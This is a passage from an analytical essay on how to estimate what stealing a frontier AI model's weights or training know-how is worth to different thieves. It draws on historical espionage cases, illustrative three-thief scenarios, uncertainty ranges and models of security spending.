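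They compare Germany's effort before the First World War to match Britain's Dreadnought, a battleship that had made earlier ones obsolete, with China's effort a century later to match American stealth fighters. Germany commissioned its first comparable battleship just under three years after the Dreadnought. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, even though Chinese hackers had taken data on American military aircraft from defence contractors.

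The nine-year difference is weaker support for the argument than it looks, because the two imitators started from different positions. Germany already built large battleships and had an industry comparable to Britain's, whereas China's aircraft industry had long relied on Soviet and Russian designs. Complexity may explain part of the delay and China's late start the rest. Fighters are also among the hardest weapons to copy, so we can't assume that the argument holds for missiles or drones. And a copy can be worth having even if it's worse than the original.

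The journal published two critical responses and a reply from Gilli and Gilli in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The strongest form of the sceptical view has since become harder to defend. China has built the J-20 in large numbers and replaced its Russian engines with Chinese ones, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. Outsiders can't tell how these aircraft compare with American ones in combat, or how much of China's progress came from theft and how much from two decades of heavy spending.

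The thief's gain was also hard to detect in a study of more ordinary thefts. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known incidents of economic espionage against American companies, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years. Failed attempts had no such effect. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 per cent over a decade, but there was no sign that Chinese exporters took over those markets.

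Kao and Tadepalli consider the trade results less certain, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Chinese companies could also have gained sales at home, which export figures don't include. Even so, the victims' large losses are not evidence that the thieves gained as much.

### What carries over to AI?

Stolen weights are more like the three captured B-29s than the Tu-4. Soviet pilots could fly the captured aircraft almost immediately, but three aircraft were too few for a bomber force, and building more took two years and 900 factories. A thief with a weights file may have to rewrite software for different chips, but can copy the file perfectly and doesn't have to reproduce 105,000 parts. Using the Tu-4 to estimate how long a thief needs to adapt stolen weights would therefore give far too long a time.

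The complexity argument has the same limitation. Training a frontier model is a complicated industrial project that relies on a lot of unwritten experience, and it is probably as hard to copy as a jet engine. But a thief with the finished weights doesn't need to do that training until it wants to build a successor.

Stolen algorithms, code and training know-how are closer to what Fuchs and the Stasi's informants supplied, and chips are the equivalent of uranium. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would need 12 months to work out a training method by itself, and that the chips for the run arrive in ten months. Stealing the method today would save it only two months, because it would still have to wait for the chips. The East German results suggest that a few stolen items would provide most of the value, that rivals near the frontier would benefit most, and that a rival with a steady supply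 of secrets might let its own research decline.

Engineers can try out many algorithmic ideas on a small model within days, while an East German chemical plant might have needed years to adopt a new process. So a rival could benefit from stolen AI methods sooner, but it could also discover them sooner on its own.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the only case that allows even a rough estimate of the percentage by which theft shortened a programme. If spying saved two years, the crash programme that began after Hiroshima took four years instead of six, a cut of one-third. Counting from 1943, when Kurchatov took charge, the cut is a little under a quarter. If the supply of uranium set the pace, the cut could be close to zero. A cautious estimate is therefore that stolen know-how saves between nothing and a third of the development time. For a rival that would need 18 months to develop its next model,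 that is zero to six months.

This range rests on one programme, to which Stalin gave every resource he could. A company with investors and a limited budget might do worse. The famous cases may also be unusually successful, because historians rarely write about thefts that produced nothing or were never discovered.

The range doesn't apply to stolen weights, and it doesn't measure what the months saved are worth. Getting the bomb two years early may have mattered enormously to Soviet foreign policy, but no estimate of the laboratory work avoided would capture that. The older cases also can't show how gains might compound. A stolen AI model might do some of the design work on the next model, whereas a stolen bomber was only something engineers could learn from.

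## How can the parts be combined into one estimate?

Valuing a particular theft means fitting together the cost of the training run, the thief's lag, its free alternatives, and its chips and skills. The work goes in this order:

1. Name the asset, the thief and the date.
2. Describe the future without the theft: when the thief would have built, bought or downloaded something equal, and what it would have spent.
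3. Estimate the replacement cost, the months gained and the capabilities gained, each as a difference from that future.
4. Cut each one to what the thief's chips and staff can handle.
5. Replace single values with ranges.
6. Report the three results side by side.

The date of the estimate matters because replacement cost falls quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that it falls about fourfold a year, so a six-month-old figure would be about twice the current cost.

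### Three thieves

Suppose three organisations each steal the example model's weights on 1 January 2027. The first is a laboratory six months behind the owner, with plenty of chips. The second is a state with a hacking unit, few chips and no AI laboratory. The third is a criminal group with $1 million.

The state and the criminals want to break into computer networks. The owner's paid service blocks requests for help with this, so their best alternative is an open-weight model. Every number here is illustrative, and the ranges used later are in brackets.

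| Assumption | Rival laboratory | State with few chips | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would build an equal model after | 6 months (4–8) | Never | Never |
| Could download an equal model after | 8 months | 8 months (4–36) | 8 months (4–36) |
| Adaptation time | 2 months (1–3) | 5 months (3–7) | 9 months |
| H100s available | 100,000 | 200 (100–400) | 32 |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.74 ($1.70–$3.53) | Owns its chips | $2.74 |
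| Training run it would otherwise pay for | 350 million chip-hours | None | None |
| Hacking attempts a day its chips allow | – | 20 (10–40) | 3 |
| Hacking attempts a day its staff can handle | – | 50 | 1 |
| Success rate with the stolen model | – | 30% | 30% |
| Success rate with the best free model | – | 10% (0–25%) | 10% |
| Frontier progress, index points a year | 14 | – | – |

**The laboratory** would have started its own 4.8-month run in early February and finished it on 1 July. A careful laboratory keeps its own project going until the stolen model works, which happens on 1 March. Cancelling the remaining four months of the run then saves $0.80 billion. The calculation includes no savings on research, because a laboratory this close behind has probably already done most of the experiments for its own model.

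**The state** was never going to train such a model, so it saves no money. It gets the stolen weights working on 1 June, three months before an equal open-weight model appears. What it gains in that time is

extra break-ins = days of advantage × attempts per day × (success rate with the stolen model − success rate with the free one)

The state makes as many attempts per day as its chips or its staff can handle, whichever is fewer. Over 90 days it makes 1,800 attempts, and the theft raises the number that succeed from 180 to 540, a gain of 360 break-ins.

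**The criminal group** needs nine months to get the model running, and an equal one is free after eight. It gains nothing.

| Result | Rival laboratory | State with few chips | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved | $0.80 billion ($0.37–$1.24 billion) | None | None |
| Months gained | 4 (3–5) | 3 (0–31) | 0 (0–27) |
| Capabilities gained | 4.7 index points at first use (3.5–5.8), falling to zero | 360 extra break-ins (0–3,720) | None (0–162 extra break-ins) |

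The ranges for the state and the criminals come from changing only the date when the open-weight model appears. If that model took three years to appear, the criminals would have 27 months of advantage, but their $1 million would pay for less than 16 months of chip rental. They would have to fund the remaining months from what they stole.

### Why not add the results together?

The laboratory saved $0.8 billion and four months by skipping the end of the same training run. If an analyst values each month of lead time at the $0.2 billion the laboratory spends on that run per month, the four months are worth another $0.8 billion. The total is then $1.6 billion, although the laboratory skipped only $0.8 billion of computing.

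The freed chips can cause the same mistake. The laboratory can either rent them out or use them to start its next model early. An estimate that includes both the rent and the months gained on the next model counts the chips twice.

Having a better model four months early can be worth something beyond the savings, for example if it wins customers. To include that in a dollar total, an analyst would have to value the four months by the profit from those customers, not by the cost of development. Outsiders can rarely do more than guess at that profit, so it is safer to report the time saved in months.

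If the stolen model also speeds up the laboratory's research, the estimate should list the extra progress separately, because it may outlast the four-month head start.

### Sampling from the ranges

Combining all the lowest values, and then all the highest, gives two extremes that may both be very unlikely. Random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, is more informative. A computer picks a value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then see the average result and how often results fall above or below any given level.

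The ranges often have to come from experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help a ransomware gang. For each input, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. They discussed one another's reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. Asking for the limits and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

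For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a PERT distribution. Its average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

This changes the criminal group's result, which was a gain of zero when calculated from only the most likely values, because that left out the chance of a very long wait for an equal open-weight model. If the wait is at least four months, most likely eight and at most 36, it averages 12 months. With nine months of adaptation, the group would gain something in about two-thirds of the samples, and its average gain would be about 3.8 months.

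Some inputs are correlated. For example, a skilled laboratory tends to be both closer behind the leader and quicker to adapt what it steals. The table shows the months gained for each combination of gap and adaptation time.

| Gap | Adapts in 1 month | Adapts in 2 months | Adapts in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 months | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 months | 7 | 6 | 5 |

If the computer picks the two inputs independently, all nine results are equally likely and the gain ranges from one month to seven. If the gap and the adaptation time rise together, only the results on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are possible, and the range shrinks to three to five months. The average is four months in both cases. The laboratory's ranges in the results table are based on the assumption that the two inputs rise together.

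Linking inputs can also widen a range. If developers stop publishing strong models, the state's free alternative will be weaker, and a free model equal to the stolen one will take longer to arrive. With a three-year wait and a free model that never succeeds, the state gains 5,580 extra break-ins, 50% more than the 3,720 from the three-year wait alone.

A simulation can keep such inputs together by drawing the thief's skill first, then drawing the gap and the adaptation time from ranges that depend on it. Murray and colleagues took all the inputs for each sample from a single expert, so a pessimistic expert's values stayed together. In the three-thief example, each sample should also use the same open-weight release date for every thief.

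### Which inputs matter most?

The simplest test changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. For the laboratory, lengthening the gap from four months to eight raises the gain from two months to six, while lengthening the adaptation time from one month to three lowers the gain from five months to three. The next table shows the same test for the state.

| Input | Range | Extra break-ins |
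|---|---|---|
| Wait for an equal open-weight model | 4 to 36 months | 0 to 3,720 |
| H100s available | 100 to 400 | 180 to 720 |
| Adaptation time | 3 to 7 months | 600 to 120 |
| Success rate of the free model | 0% to 25% | 540 to 90 |

The estimate depends far more on how long the state would otherwise wait for a comparable open-weight model than on any other input. Without an estimate of that wait, an intelligence agency could count the state's chips carefully and still not know whether the theft would be worth much.

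Changing one input at a time misses the effects of linked inputs. Murray and colleagues therefore also measured how far the whole distribution of results shifts when one input is fixed. Their four inputs were the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing any one of them exactly would still have left most of it.

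### Would an attacker think it worthwhile?

A defender can use the estimated value of the theft to repeat the break-even test against RAND's attacker budgets. If the theft is worth $0.80 billion to the laboratory, a $10 million operation breaks even with a 1.25 per cent chance of success. At the bottom of the range, $0.37 billion, it needs a 2.7 per cent chance. The uncertainty about the value hardly matters here, because the operation looks attractive at either value unless the laboratory fears being caught.

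The state's gain has no price, but the defender can work out what each extra break-in would cost the state. If a $10 million operation has a 10 per cent chance of success, it would yield an average of 36 extra break-ins, at about $280,000 each. Someone who knows what the state wants from those networks can judge whether it would pay that much.

If the criminal group makes one attempt a day, an average gain of 3.8 months means about 23 extra break-ins. But if it spends its $1 million on a theft with a 5 per cent chance of success, it can expect roughly one extra break-in, so it would probably do better with a free model.

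RAND points out that its experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the overall chance is higher if many attackers try. Dean repeats RAND's figure of more than 100 operations a year worldwide at the $10 million level, against all kinds of targets. If ten of them targeted the same model, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40 per cent.

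### How much should the owner spend on protection?

Theft value helps to predict who will attack. The right amount to spend on defence depends on the damage a theft would do:

yearly benefit of a defence = reduction in the yearly chance of theft × damage from a theft

Suppose a defence costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. It pays for itself if a theft would do at least $1 billion of damage.

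*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the best-known result on how much to spend on security, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. For the two kinds of defence they considered, the best amount was never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the loss. If the example model's owner would lose $2 billion from a theft, and a theft has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $200 million a year and the limit is about $74 million a year.

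That limit may be too low for an AI model that states want to steal. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest. With such an attacker, the defender's best choice can be to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb result generally underestimates the spending a prudent defence needs.

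The limit also covers only the owner's loss, and much of the harm may fall on other people. In the example, the state saves no money and the owner might lose no customers, but 360 more organisations suffer a break-in. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025), a study of cyber incidents, puts the median loss from a significant incident at almost $3 million. At $3 million each, the victims would lose about $1.1 billion.

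Even that could be far too low, because a few very expensive incidents account for much of the total. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of loss estimates, includes a dataset of 1,900 incidents with a median loss of $196,000 and a mean of $19.1 million, almost a hundred times as much. CISA warns that extreme cases distort the mean, which makes it a poor guide to a typical incident, but an estimate of the total harm from hundreds of break-ins has to allow for those cases.

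Economists later extended the Gordon-Loeb model to count harm to outsiders. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), this raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of that expected harm. A 10 per cent chance of $1.1 billion in harm would add at most about $40 million a year to the owner's $74 million. A company that counts only its own losses has no financial reason to spend the extra money, so the government might have to require or fund it.

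The harm can also be much smaller than the laboratory's gain, since the laboratory saves $0.80 billion even if it never takes a customer from the owner. Whether the public is worse off depends on what the laboratory builds next.

### Should anyone put a number on it?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to combine the parts into one estimate. They leave developers to decide which insights deserve protection. A developer would have to weigh whether an insight enables harmful capabilities, how likely others are to discover it, and how close the developer's competitors are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider these questions beyond the scope of their work.

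Such caution is justified because a bad valuation method can stay in use for years when there are no confirmed thefts to test it against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Expert estimates don't fully solve the problem. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to recruit nine. One of the nine apparently ignored the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of it. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

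Sometimes a single assumption that nobody can test determines the estimate. Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks* (2025) estimated for the British government that such theft cost the country between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. The entire range comes from uncertainty about whether all the attacks in its database succeeded. The study also measured only what victims lost.

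The state's result has the same weakness, which is easy to exploit. Someone who wants more security spending can report thousands of extra break-ins by assuming a three-year wait for an equal open-weight model, and an opponent can report none by assuming a four-month wait. CISA warns that companies selling security products tend to overstate how severe and likely the damage is, and an AI developer asking for government protection might be tempted to do the same.

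The main reply is that every security budget implies a valuation. A company that turns down the $50 million defence described above is acting as if a theft would do less than $1 billion of damage, even if nobody has calculated that figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that using numbers shows where people disagree, and that later evidence can prove a numerical estimate wrong. A prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute than a prediction that it will rise tenfold.

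The budget does imply a number, but that number may be a poor estimate, because a company may buy the defence mainly to protect customer data, or turn it down because it would slow research. Writing an estimate down can also lead people to trust it more than they should, especially once others quote it without the range.

Officials can use a range without claiming to know more than they do. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025), published alongside a cybersecurity bill, gave both ends of the Alma Economics estimate.

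A break-even calculation, which CISA also suggests for security spending, avoids the need for a single estimate. Suppose the state is the only likely thief, and count only the losses of the organisations it breaks into. At $3 million per break-in, the $50 million defence pays for itself if the theft would lead to at least 333 extra break-ins. The state gains 120 of these a month, so its advantage would have to last about 2.8 months. Adapting the model takes five months, so the defence is worth buying if an equal open-weight model is at least 7.8 months away. Nobody can be sure of that date, but people who follow open-weight models can argue about it with evidence more easily than about a claim that the weights are worth $1 billion.
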